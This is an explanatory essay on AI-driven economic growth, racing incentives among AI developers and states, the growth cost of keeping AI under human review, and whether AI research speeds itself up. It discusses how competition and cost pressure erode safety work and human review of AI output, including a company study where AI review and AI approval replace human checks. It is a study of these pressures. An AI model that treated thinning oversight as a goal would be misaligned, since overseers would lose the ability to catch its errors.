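# AI-driven economic growth and the incentives of AI developers and states

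## Growth, automation and rivalry: the concepts needed

AI-driven economic growth is growth in output that comes from machines taking over work that only people could do before, including research. Economists have mostly asked how large this growth could be and who would receive the income. Another question is whether the prospect of such growth gives AI developers and governments reasons to develop AI faster than is safe. The developers are the few companies that train the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the governments are those that host these companies or compete with them.

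The argument that it does has four steps.

1. AI may raise the rate of economic growth, and the rate of progress in AI itself.
2. Faster growth enlarges the *prize* (what a company or state gains by arriving before its rivals, over and above what it gains by arriving at all). It also raises the *cost of delay*, the income, power or position given up for each month of slower development, and it makes an early lead harder to overturn.
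3. Rivals who see this respond by hurrying.
4. Safety work that costs time or computing power loses out.

Each of the four steps can fail. A task that nobody can automate may limit output and keep growth at its current rate. Even if growth speeds up, the leader may gain little if followers can copy what it did. Companies that fear the same catastrophe may restrain one another. And customers, courts or regulators may make carelessness so expensive that even a company in a hurry pays for safety. Someone who gives each step an 80 percent chance, given the steps before it, should give the whole chain about 41 percent.

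### Output, capital and labour

Economists describe what an economy can produce with a production function. The commonest is

Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a)

Here Y is a year's output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour, and A is technology, which covers everything that lets the same machines and workers produce more. The exponent a lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly output depends on capital; one third is a usual value for rich countries. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output. If a is one third, doubling capital alone raises output by only 26 percent, because a worker can use only so many machines. Another 26 percent rise then takes twice as much new capital as the first.

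Saving and investing therefore cannot keep incomes rising forever. If people invest a constant share of output, capital eventually grows at the same rate as output, and the formula implies that output per person grows at the growth rate of A divided by (1−a). For incomes to rise by 2 percent a year, technology has to improve by about 1.3 percent a year. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that US growth has stayed near 2 percent for 150 years, through the arrival of electrification, the computer and the internet. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, attribute this steadiness to the scarcity of workers. Capital accumulates along with output but labour does not, so inventors profit most from technology that lets each hour of labour produce more.

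If a firm can buy a machine that does whatever a worker does, L no longer depends on the size of the population. Firms split their investment between ordinary equipment and artificial workers, the two grow together, and output becomes proportional to the whole stock of machines. If each unit of that stock yields half a unit of output a year, the economy reinvests 30 percent of output, and 5 percent of the stock wears out each year, the stock grows by 10 percent a year without any new ideas. If better technology then doubles the yield, the rate rises to 25 percent. This is *accelerating growth*, in which the growth rate rises, whereas in steady exponential growth it stays constant. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) calls labour "accumulable" if reinvested output can increase it. Models that assume accumulable labour can produce *explosive growth*, meaning growth of world output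 above about 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the modern rate.

Land and minerals remain in fixed supply, but their share of income is below 5 percent. If the model holds that share at 5 percent, Trammell and Korinek's formula has the same form as the one above, with 0.95 in place of one third. Technology that improves by 1.3 percent a year would then support growth of about 27 percent a year. This result depends heavily on the share staying small, and Trammell and Korinek allow that resources could eventually limit output more strongly.

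Nothing like this has appeared in the statistics. Trammell and Korinek report that growth is not rising and that capital still complements labour more than it replaces it, and a check with data up to 2025 did not change these findings. They also make the fair point that the national accounts would give little warning if research were automated first.

Jones has a more general reason for expecting delay. A desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive, because a person must still decide what to compute. A *bottleneck* is a task or input like this one that limits total output and that nobody can automate or expand quickly. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, gives one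 of Jones's illustrative calculations. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, assumed to be half of the economy's inputs, the level of GDP would rise once, by 19 percent. Spread over twenty years, that rise would add less than one percentage point a year to growth.

For an economy of $29 trillion, the size of the US economy in 2024, it is also about $5.5 trillion a year. A company that expected to collect even a small part of that would foresee a large gain, even while the growth statistics barely changed. So a wrong growth forecast would weaken the rest of the argument less than one might suppose.

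### Research that gets harder

Technology comes from research. Everyone who builds computers can use the same design for a better one, whereas each computer serves only one worker at a time. This is why ideas can sustain growth when capital cannot. But new ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues (2020), quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, found that US research productivity halves every 13 years. To keep growth constant, the number of researchers (or what they can do) has to double every 13 years, or grow by about 5.3 percent a year.

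This has two separate causes. Each advance leaves harder problems for the next researcher. Also, a thousand researchers working at once achieve less than a thousand times what one achieves, because they duplicate each other's work and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Trammell and Korinek write the growth rate of technology as proportional to A^(−β)·L^λ, where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, β measures how quickly problems get harder, and λ measures the returns to adding researchers. In steady growth, technology grows at the growth rate of the number of researchers times λ/β. They take from Bloom and colleagues an estimate of about one third for λ/β, which means that technology grows about 1% a year when the number of researchers grows 3% a year.

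AI that does research would ease the shortage of researchers, and each improvement in AI would add to the supply. Whether these gains outpace the growing difficulty of research depends on *feedback strength*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough calculation in which the feedback loops are currently too weak to sustain an acceleration by themselves, though they seem to be strengthening.

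### What a head start is worth

Companies usually measure a lead in months, but the size of the capability gap also depends on the speed of progress. If capability doubles every 12 months, a developer with a six-month lead has systems 2^(6/12), or about 1.4, times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every 3 months, the same lead amounts to two doublings, and the developer's systems are 4 times as capable.

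When progress accelerates, a lead of a given number of months also becomes more valuable over time. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, sets out an illustrative scenario in which capability runs from 0, a system that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, a system that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the halfway point comes after about 15. A follower three months behind is therefore only halfway along when the leader finishes. By the same equations, the first three months cover only about 4 percent of the distance. Gan assumed these speeds rather than measuring them, but the pattern holds for any process that speeds up. A lag that seems harmless early on matters much more later, so a company that foresees this has reason to defend small leads from the beginning.

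All of this assumes that the lead in months is fixed, which it may not be. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists several ways for a follower to catch up. It can train its own model on the answers of the leader's model (distillation). A state can steal the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), and current security at AI companies would not stop a determined state. A state that expected to be dominated might also sabotage the leader's data centres. If faster progress cut the follower's lag from six months to six weeks, doubling every 3 months would give a ratio of 1.4 again, and acceleration would not have increased the leader's advantage.

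### Discounting and hazard

Delay costs a company money even without a rival. Money received today can earn a return, so the company discounts later income. At a discount rate r, a sum due after a time t is worth e^(−rt) of its face value now. Gan assumes a rate of 0.25 percent a month, at which a year's delay costs about 3 percent. That alone is a weak reason to hurry. A company would gain from waiting a year if that lowered its chance of ruin by four percentage points.

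Rapid growth would change this calculation, because the interest rate follows the return on capital, and machines that build machines may have a very high return. At an interest rate of 25 percent a year, delaying a benefit by a year reduces its present value by 22 percent. A higher rate also reduces the present value of distant harm. A loss thirty years away counts for about 41 percent of its size at 3 percent a year, but less than 0.1 percent at 25 percent.

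*Hazard* is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. Suppose it is 1 percent a month for a year. The chance of avoiding catastrophe all year is 0.99^12, or 0.886, so the chance of catastrophe is about 11 percent. This is less than 12 percent because the later months matter only if the earlier ones passed safely. In continuous time, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the period, here 0.12.

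Hazard reduces the value of a company's future profit much as a second discount rate would. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival firms and weights each firm's future profit both by discounting and by the chance that no disaster has happened before then. At the two monthly rates used above, profit a year away is worth 86 percent of its face value.

However, the hazard depends on what developers do. Gan divides it into the danger of having a powerful system in use, which accumulates each month, and the danger of each step to a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. Slower development gives safety researchers more time before each step, but it also means more months of using the existing systems. Delay therefore lowers the total risk only if people learn enough in the meantime.

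A developer also counts only part of the danger it creates. If a catastrophe would ruin three equal companies, each weighs its own loss and ignores the two thirds of the industry's loss that falls on the others, as well as any harm to people outside the industry. The ignored part is the *hazard externality*.

### Two games that look alike

Whether rivals hurry depends on what each expects the others to do. The standard tool for analysing this is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no party could do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium is stable in this sense, but it may still be bad for every party.

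Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the following payoffs to describe the situation as advocates of a race see it. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A hurries** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by hurrying and 3 by slowing. If B hurries, A gets 2 by hurrying and 0 by slowing. A therefore does better by hurrying whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both hurry and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed. A promise to slow does not help, because each would gain by breaking it.

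Change one payoff, the reward for hurrying while the other slows, from 4 to 2:

| Coordination problem | B slows | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A hurries** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(The payoff when both hurry is also lower here, but that alone would not change either company's choice.) Each company now prefers to slow if the other slows and to hurry if the other hurries, so both slowing and both hurrying are equilibria. With these numbers, A should slow if it thinks B is more likely than not to slow. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. The companies lack confidence in each other, which inspection or a credible announcement could supply. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, and that the threat of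 retaliation in repeated dealings can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, but this classification is hardly evidence of which game AI developers are in. That depends mainly on the reward for getting ahead alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead would bring lasting dominance, so they lower this reward from 4 to 3, equal to the payoff for mutual restraint, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. With their payoffs, though, racing still never does worse than holding back, and it does better if there is any chance that the other side races. Their case therefore depends on a further claim, that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

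Risk can also create a dilemma where there was none. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the unsafe choice gives a player more points in every round, whatever the other player does. Without risk there is no dilemma, because two unsafe players each expect 68 points over the whole game and two safe players each expect 59. But unsafe play builds up a chance of losing everything. Once that chance passes about 13 percent, two unsafe players do worse than two safe ones, even though the unsafe choice still looks better in each round.

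Greater danger does not always worsen the dilemma. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers end up *racing* (here, developing at top speed) when the hazard is low, either racing or *pacing* (deliberately slowing development so that safety can keep up) when it is middling, and never racing when it is high. The paper starts from September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to pace the frontier. Sam Altman of OpenAI and other heads of AI companies soon supported the call. One would expect such support in a coordination problem, but also in a prisoner's dilemma, where every company would like the others to slow, so one cannot tell from the statements alone which game this is.

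### How hurry squeezes safety

An AI company divides its computing power between serving customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. In Gan's scenario, a company at full speed puts 50 percent into capability research and 5 percent into safety. If it doubled the safety share by taking five points from capability research, it would finish about 18 days later by Gan's equations. That delay would matter very little to a company without rivals. But progress near the end of the scenario is so fast that when a rival that made no such change finished, this company would still be about a sixth of the distance behind.

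Faster AI development leaves safety researchers less time, even if their share of the chips stays the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have each generation of systems for half as long before the next replaces it, so they know less when AI reaches each level of capability. Advocates of speed answer that researchers need advanced systems, both to study and to use as assistants. This answer has some merit, since a month of safety research may be more useful later on, but faster development still leaves fewer months for that research.

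Outside pressure could keep AI developers from neglecting safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* lists market forces, regulation and liability among the things that make it costly to neglect product safety. They probably work best for harms that customers can notice and courts can put a price on. A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so liability does little to prevent a catastrophe whose damages would far exceed the company's assets. Preventing harm on that scale has to depend mostly on regulation. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management at AI companies was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to write some of the practices into law.

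## How much growth full automation could bring, and what human oversight would cost

### How machines that replace workers could speed up growth

Annual growth in world output first exceeded 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400, and 3 percent shortly after 1900. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains this acceleration by a loop in which more ideas raise output, more output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. The loop ended around 1880, when people in the richer countries began to have fewer children as output grew. Income per person in the richest countries has since grown steadily at about 2 percent a year. If AI systems could replace people in both production and research, more output could pay for more AI systems, and the loop would resume.

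Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a curve to data on economic output going back to 10,000 BCE, and the curve reaches infinite output in 2047. This isn't a forecast, since nothing physical becomes infinite and the early figures are uncertain. But the long record makes it harder to treat 2 percent growth as fixed.

Part of the argument, as the previous section showed, needs no new ideas at all. If machines do all the work, the stock of machines K grows at the rate

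g = s·(Y/K) − d

where s is the share of output that people save and invest, Y/K is yearly output per dollar of machines, and d is the share of the stock that wears out each year. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the US capital stock at $70 trillion. With GDP of $29 trillion, Y/K is about 0.41. Suppose an economy run by machines alone had the same ratio, saved 25 percent of its output and lost 5 percent of its stock a year. It would grow by 0.25 × 0.41 − 0.05, or about 5 percent a year. To grow by 30 percent it would need a Y/K of 1.4, so that each machine earned back its price in under nine months.

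Such returns are possible if artificial workers are cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second. At the hardware prices they used, a computer that fast cost about $15,000, while the average American worker produces roughly $176,000 a year. In their model, which includes ordinary capital as well as AI workers, growth exceeds 30 percent if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the savings rate. At $15,000 per AI worker, a savings rate of 20 percent is enough, and Western countries have often saved that much. However, this assumes that the AI's software is as efficient as the brain. In the same model, an AI worker costing ten times as much would cut growth from 30 percent to about 6 percent.

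Research then adds increasing returns. Suppose that doubling all the machines, with technology unchanged, multiplies output by 2^b. Some of the extra output goes into research, which improves technology and raises output again. Growth accelerates if b + λ/β is greater than 1, where λ/β is the ratio from the previous section that compares the returns to research with its growing difficulty. Erdil and Besiroglu take this ratio to be 0.32, so b only has to exceed 0.68, which means that doubling the machines has to raise output by a little over 60 percent. If land and minerals keep their share of about 5 percent, b is 0.95, well above the threshold.

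Full automation might happen without a sudden advance in AI. Trammell and Korinek point out that wages rise as the economy grows, so any machine that can do all human work at a fixed cost eventually becomes cheaper than human workers.

Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is plausible too, because a slowly growing population supplies few new researchers. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They see regulation as a serious potential obstacle, but think it would require lasting global coordination despite strong incentives to deploy AI. If they are right, the prospect of growth makes restraint both costly in lost output and hard to organise.

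### What the remaining tasks can hold back

All of this assumes that machines take over nearly all the work. Critics reply that a few tasks left to people would be enough to hold output down. Consider a job with ten steps of one hour each. If a machine does nine of the steps instantly, the job still takes an hour, so a worker who used to finish one job in ten hours now finishes ten. In mathematical terms, the worker's output is the harmonic mean of the speeds of the ten steps:

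output = 1 / (0.9/∞ + 0.1/1) = 10

Improving the nine automated steps further adds nothing to output, because the work left to people limits it. Automating half of the steps would only have doubled output, while automating 99 percent would raise it a hundredfold, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few steps.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the remaining tasks weak links. Their model includes an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions, as in the ten-step job. Their calculations use σ = 0.3. If machines become infinitely productive at 90 percent of tasks and people produce no more of the rest than before, output rises by a factor of 10^(σ/(1−σ)), or about 2.7. If everyone whose task disappeared could move to the remaining tasks and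 do them equally well, the factor would be 10^(1/(1−σ)), or about 27. The actual factor is probably between the two, since an accountant who loses their job would need time to retrain as a nurse.

Growth by a factor of 2.7 over twenty years is about 5 percent a year, and growth by a factor of 27 is about 18 percent a year. So weak links still allow a couple of decades of rapid growth if automation is quick. They rule out growth that keeps accelerating while people still do something essential.

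The best evidence for weak links comes from computers. Computing has become vastly more plentiful, but the share of US business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. Its falling price outweighed its growing quantity, as one would expect if cheap computing cannot replace the scarce things it is used with. The value of 0.3 also fits a survey of earlier estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. But those estimates describe machines that could do only some kinds of work, so we cannot infer from them whether any essential task will stay out of reach of AI.

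Jones and Tonetti also find that automation contributed a great deal to past growth. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, they estimate, the US private business sector would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023. Automation's share of growth depends on whether one counts the gains that come after a firm switches to a machine. A firm typically switches when the machine costs the same as the worker, so the switch itself gains nothing, and the benefit comes later as the machine improves. (Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, gives automation's share of past growth as around half.) To measure which tasks firms had automated, Jones and Tonetti queried ChatGPT's Deep Research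 tool, a step they call heroic.

In the model, growth rises to only 2.5 percent by 2075 if historical patterns continue. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did, income becomes infinite around 2060. This explosion comes only when the last weak links disappear. The model is consistent with the case for explosive growth on this point, and the disagreement is about when, if ever, those links will disappear.

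Daron Acemoglu is more pessimistic about the next decade. Jones and Tonetti report his estimate that AI will raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage point a year. For example, if AI could profitably take over 4 percent of all work and cut the cost of that work by a fifth, productivity would rise by 0.8 percent, or 0.08 points a year for ten years. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) gives two reasons to expect modest effects: firms can profitably automate only a limited share of tasks, and the measured savings come mostly from tasks that are easy for AI. This argument is strong for the systems that economists have studied, but much weaker for AI that could do the remaining 96 percent of work, because the calculation assumes a fixed share of automated tasks and such AI would raise that share.

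### What forecasters expect

Official forecasts do not include a takeoff in growth. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) reports that the US Congressional Budget Office expected growth to slow from 2.1 percent in 2025 to 1.5 percent by 2045. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reworked Acemoglu's calculation with different data and estimated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to growth, at least seven times his figure. Even that increase would leave US growth below 3 percent.

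People closer to AI development tend to expect more growth. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has suggested that human-level AI could plausibly bring growth of about 5 percent a year. In the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor notes that growth in the fastest of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios reaches 13 percent by 2040, and predicts at least 30 percent by then on the grounds that automation will come earlier. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously they take weak links. In an earlier version of the Jones and Tonetti paper, which Coey quotes, output was only 4 percent higher by 2040.

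Recent productivity data do not yet show a takeoff in growth. In US private business, the part of growth that more workers and more capital cannot explain averaged 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. Sytsma's starting value for 2025, taken from Federal Reserve data, is about 0.9 percent, though the two series may not match exactly. If most of the gain comes when the last tasks are automated, growth would be slow until then, so slow growth today is only weak evidence against fast growth later.

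### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma's own study, for the American research organisation RAND, is about how much growth an economy would give up by keeping AI under human direction. It compares two extreme scenarios for 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people with their work. In Agent World, AI systems do any job at least as well as people and can copy themselves.

Both worlds use the production function from the previous section, with a capital exponent of 0.35. In Tool World, only people count as labour. In Agent World, labour is the number of people plus the number of AI agents, with each agent worth between 1 and 10 human workers. The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy owns. The economy spends between 0.3 and 10 percent of its output on this hardware, whose price falls by 15 percent a year. Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030,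 cheaper hardware also raises the number of agents that each unit of hardware supports.

In Tool World, AI also makes each human researcher 10 to 90 percent more productive, while in Agent World it adds AI researchers, each doing the work of 1 to 20 people. In both worlds, ideas get harder to find and the human workforce grows at the same slow rate.

Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, so Sytsma used a Monte Carlo simulation. He ran the model 1,000 times, drawing the uncertain values at random from chosen ranges each time, and compared the two worlds in each run. The results below are averages across those runs.

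| | Mean growth a year | Median growth a year | Mean GDP in 2045 (no-AI economy = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-AI economy | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World. The study variously describes the Agent World economy of 2045 as three times and nearly four times the size of the Tool World economy. The calculated mean is 3.55 times.

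These figures look inconsistent, because an economy that grows by 5.8 percent a year rather than 2.0 percent is only (1.058/1.020)^20, or about 2.1, times as large after twenty years, not nearly four times. They differ because Sytsma averaged the size ratios of the separate runs, and a few runs have very large ratios. For example, if nine of ten runs had a growth gap of 2.6 points and one had a gap of 15, the average gap would be 3.8 points and the average size ratio would be 3.0, but Agent World would be only about 1.7 times as large in nine of the ten runs. The median gap in Sytsma's runs is also 2.6 points, so 1.7 is a better guide to a typical run than "nearly four".

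The number of agents that a unit of hardware supports varies by a factor of 1,000 between runs, and it explains more of the growth gap than anything else. Sytsma calls this range highly speculative, with no direct evidence behind it. The 1,000 runs therefore show what follows from his ranges, but not how likely each outcome is.

Much of the study's result also follows from its definitions. Agents in Agent World are perfect substitutes for human workers, so no weak link can hold output back. Sytsma also assumes that the safety problems have been solved and that the transition is frictionless, and he presents the outcome as an upper bound. Tool World is far stricter than what most people mean by oversight. A company where AI writes whole programs and an engineer checks them belongs somewhere between the two worlds. The 3.8 points are thus the growth lost by having no artificial workers at all,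 under assumptions that favour such workers. Having people check their work could reduce growth by much less.

In runs where agents end up as at least 90 percent of all researchers, Agent World's annual growth is at least 25 percentage points higher than Tool World's by 2045. Where they make up less than a quarter, the gain is marginal. Sytsma suggests that cautious, partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefit. But the agents' share of research results from the values drawn in each run. When agents are cheap and capable, there are many of them and growth is fast. It does not follow from these runs that an economy would lose most of its growth under a rule keeping half of all researchers human.

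Sytsma also estimates that, at a discount rate of 8 percent, enabling agents to start replicating one year earlier is worth 60 percent of a year's GDP in the median run, or about 5 percent of GDP ($1.4 trillion) for each month. This *cost of delay* for the whole economy would be a powerful argument against any safety measure that took time.

The estimate is probably too high even if the model's assumptions are right. Sytsma moves the whole path of output forward by a year, including growth that would have happened anyway. By the same formula, an economy growing at a steady 2 percent with no takeoff would show a gain of about 20 percent of GDP. Removing this gain would cut the median value by roughly a third. The estimates also range from 20 percent of GDP at the 5th percentile to 380 percent at the 95th.

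Sytsma calculates that safety and other benefits worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP would make up for the output that Tool World loses by 2045. The lower figure applies to the most risk-averse planner, who gives little weight to the few runs with very high output. Sytsma calls this threshold relatively modest, since a catastrophe could cost far more.

### When human review becomes the bottleneck

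People might keep oversight for themselves even if machines could do it. Trammell and Korinek mention human oversight, with people as the final judges of the values AI should follow, among the work that may survive full automation. If oversight does remain human work, it will be a weak link that society has chosen to keep.

Suppose the ten-hour job consists of nine hours writing a program and one hour reviewing it. Before automation, halving the review time saves half an hour, so a worker finishes about 5 percent more jobs. Once AI writes the program instantly, only the review remains, and halving it doubles output. The same cut now brings a percentage gain about twenty times as large, and the incentive to make it grows with every advance in automating the rest of the work.

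*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output within a year with the help of AI. The company measured output by the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that normally go into the product only after colleagues have checked them. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

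The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The announcement itself had little effect. Developers produced about 12 percent more when they started using AI, and the gain grew as they used it more. After allowing for company-wide changes in each month, their output rose to about 1.46 times their own earlier level. That figure is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools. The number of pull requests is a poor measure of the code's value, but the new pull requests were larger than the old ones, so developers did not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

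Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The company closed the gap mainly by having AI review the code. The share of pull requests that got an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent, and the share that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share with a review in which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent.

Multiplying the shares by the total gives about 1.7 times as many human reviews with written comments as before, but roughly nine times as many pull requests went without any human review. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month and approved twice as many changes without comment. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to get from a first human review to approval. Late in the study, the company began to let AI approve some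 changes automatically.

He and his colleagues regard the company as close to an ideal case for AI adoption, with generous tool budgets and many new projects, so other firms may gain less. Its main product is a customer support platform, where mistakes are usually easy to undo. Still, human review declined there without anyone having to decide that oversight was unimportant, because management rewarded merged changes and reviewers ran short of time.

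The growth lost to a firm rule on human review depends on how many hours of checking each unit of output needs. Suppose that checking a piece of work takes 1 percent of the time a person once needed to do it. If everyone became a reviewer, the economy could produce a hundred times as much as today. At 30 percent growth a year, it would reach that limit in just under 18 years. If checking took 10 percent of the time, the limit would be ten times today's output, reached in about nine years. Until then, the rule would add reviewers' wages and some delay. After that, output could grow only as fast as the number of reviewers or their speed increased.

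So a review requirement might slow growth only a little for years and then a great deal. Better tools for reviewers, or checking only a random sample of the work, would delay the larger slowdown. Checking a tenth of the work takes a tenth of the reviewers and reveals common faults well, but it would miss a single disastrous action nine times out of ten.

Growth models rarely include rules that reserve work for people. *GATE* (2025), a large model of AI automation, accounts for tasks that complement each other and for inputs in fixed supply, but it leaves out regulations that could keep work for lawyers or judges, for example. A government therefore cannot use it to estimate the economic cost of such a rule.

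### Whether oversight pays for itself

One could reply that companies have their own reasons to keep people in charge. An AI system that deletes a customer's data or ships broken code costs its owner money, so a sensible company will pay for some review whatever its rivals do.

The data from the software company only weakly support this. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, though it should have risen if thinner review had let in many more faults. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. By the measures its managers could see, less human review had done the company almost no harm. But these measures miss service failures, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain, and He and colleagues say that they cannot rule out such problems. One warning sign is that bug fixes per developer rose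 2.6-fold, against 1.8-fold for pull requests overall. The data do not show whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones made by AI.

The reply is right in principle. A review is worthwhile for a company if the chance that it catches a serious fault, multiplied by what the fault would cost the company, exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time. If a review costs $100 and catches a serious fault once in 200 times, it is worthwhile when such a fault would cost more than $20,000. A serious fault in a bank's payment system would easily cost more than that, so a bank would keep its reviewers even if no law required it.

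If AI improves until the review catches a fault only once in 2,000 times, the fault has to cost more than $200,000 for the review to pay for itself. Meanwhile, the reviewer's time becomes more valuable because more finished work is waiting for approval. Companies may respond by giving AI larger jobs, where each mistake costs more, which would restore some of the reason to check. But oversight pays for itself when it catches frequent and expensive mistakes, so as AI becomes more reliable, a profit-seeking company will probably buy less oversight for the same work.

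The reply is weakest for rare disasters that mostly hurt other people. Suppose an action by an AI system has a one in a million chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $1 million, so a $10,000 review that would reliably prevent the disaster is well worth its cost to society. But a company with $1 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1,000, and it would skip the review even if it understood the danger perfectly.

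Such dangers may also come before the large gains in growth. Jones observes that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damage to a single link can do great harm. For example, a criminal could use an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. An economy with such an AI might still be growing at only 2 or 3 percent a year.

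## Automated AI research and whether progress speeds itself up

An AI company sells a product that can also do some of the company's own research. If today's models help to build better ones, and those help to build the next, AI progress could speed up well before the wider economy does. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow once a machine could outdo people at designing machines. An explosion may not follow, because each improvement also uses up some of the easier ideas. Progress will accelerate only if better models speed up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down.

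### The condition for acceleration

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of useful work that a given set of chips can do with it. As with technology in general, its growth rate depends on research effort and on how hard the remaining problems are:

growth rate of S = c·E^λ·S^(−β)

Here E is research effort and c is a constant. As before, λ measures the returns to adding researchers and β measures how quickly problems get harder. Suppose AI does all the research and the company buys no more chips. Doubling the software's efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E doubles whenever S does. Replacing E with S makes the growth rate proportional to S^(λ−β). This rate rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller.

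Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. Two cases that both start with a doubling in six months end up far apart:

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.35, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Third doubling | 5.2 months | 7.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 15.3 months |
| All ten doublings | 3.7 years | 8.3 years |

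In the first case, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 0.5/(1 − 0.933), or about 7.5 years, and S becomes infinite in the equation at that point. In the second case, each doubling takes 1.11 times as long as the last, so progress slows but never stops. The two would be hard to tell apart at first, since three doublings take 17 months in the first case and 20 in the second.

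If people still do part of the research, acceleration needs a higher ratio of λ to β. For example, if doubling S adds only about 40 percent to total research effort, λ must be more than twice β.

Nobody can observe λ or β directly, but their ratio is easier to estimate. When software improves at a steady rate, λ/β equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the research staff of leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. Taking logarithms gives a ratio of 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, just above the threshold of 1. The earlier estimates he collects range from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models. The comparable figure for the economy as a whole was about one third, so research on AI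 software seems unusually responsive to effort.

Tadepalli's 95 percent interval is wide, however, running from 0.45 to 2.52, and reasonable changes to the inputs can change the answer. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives a ratio of exactly 1. Combining Tadepalli's efficiency growth with their effort growth gives 0.84, and combining their efficiency growth with his staff growth gives 1.28.

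### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

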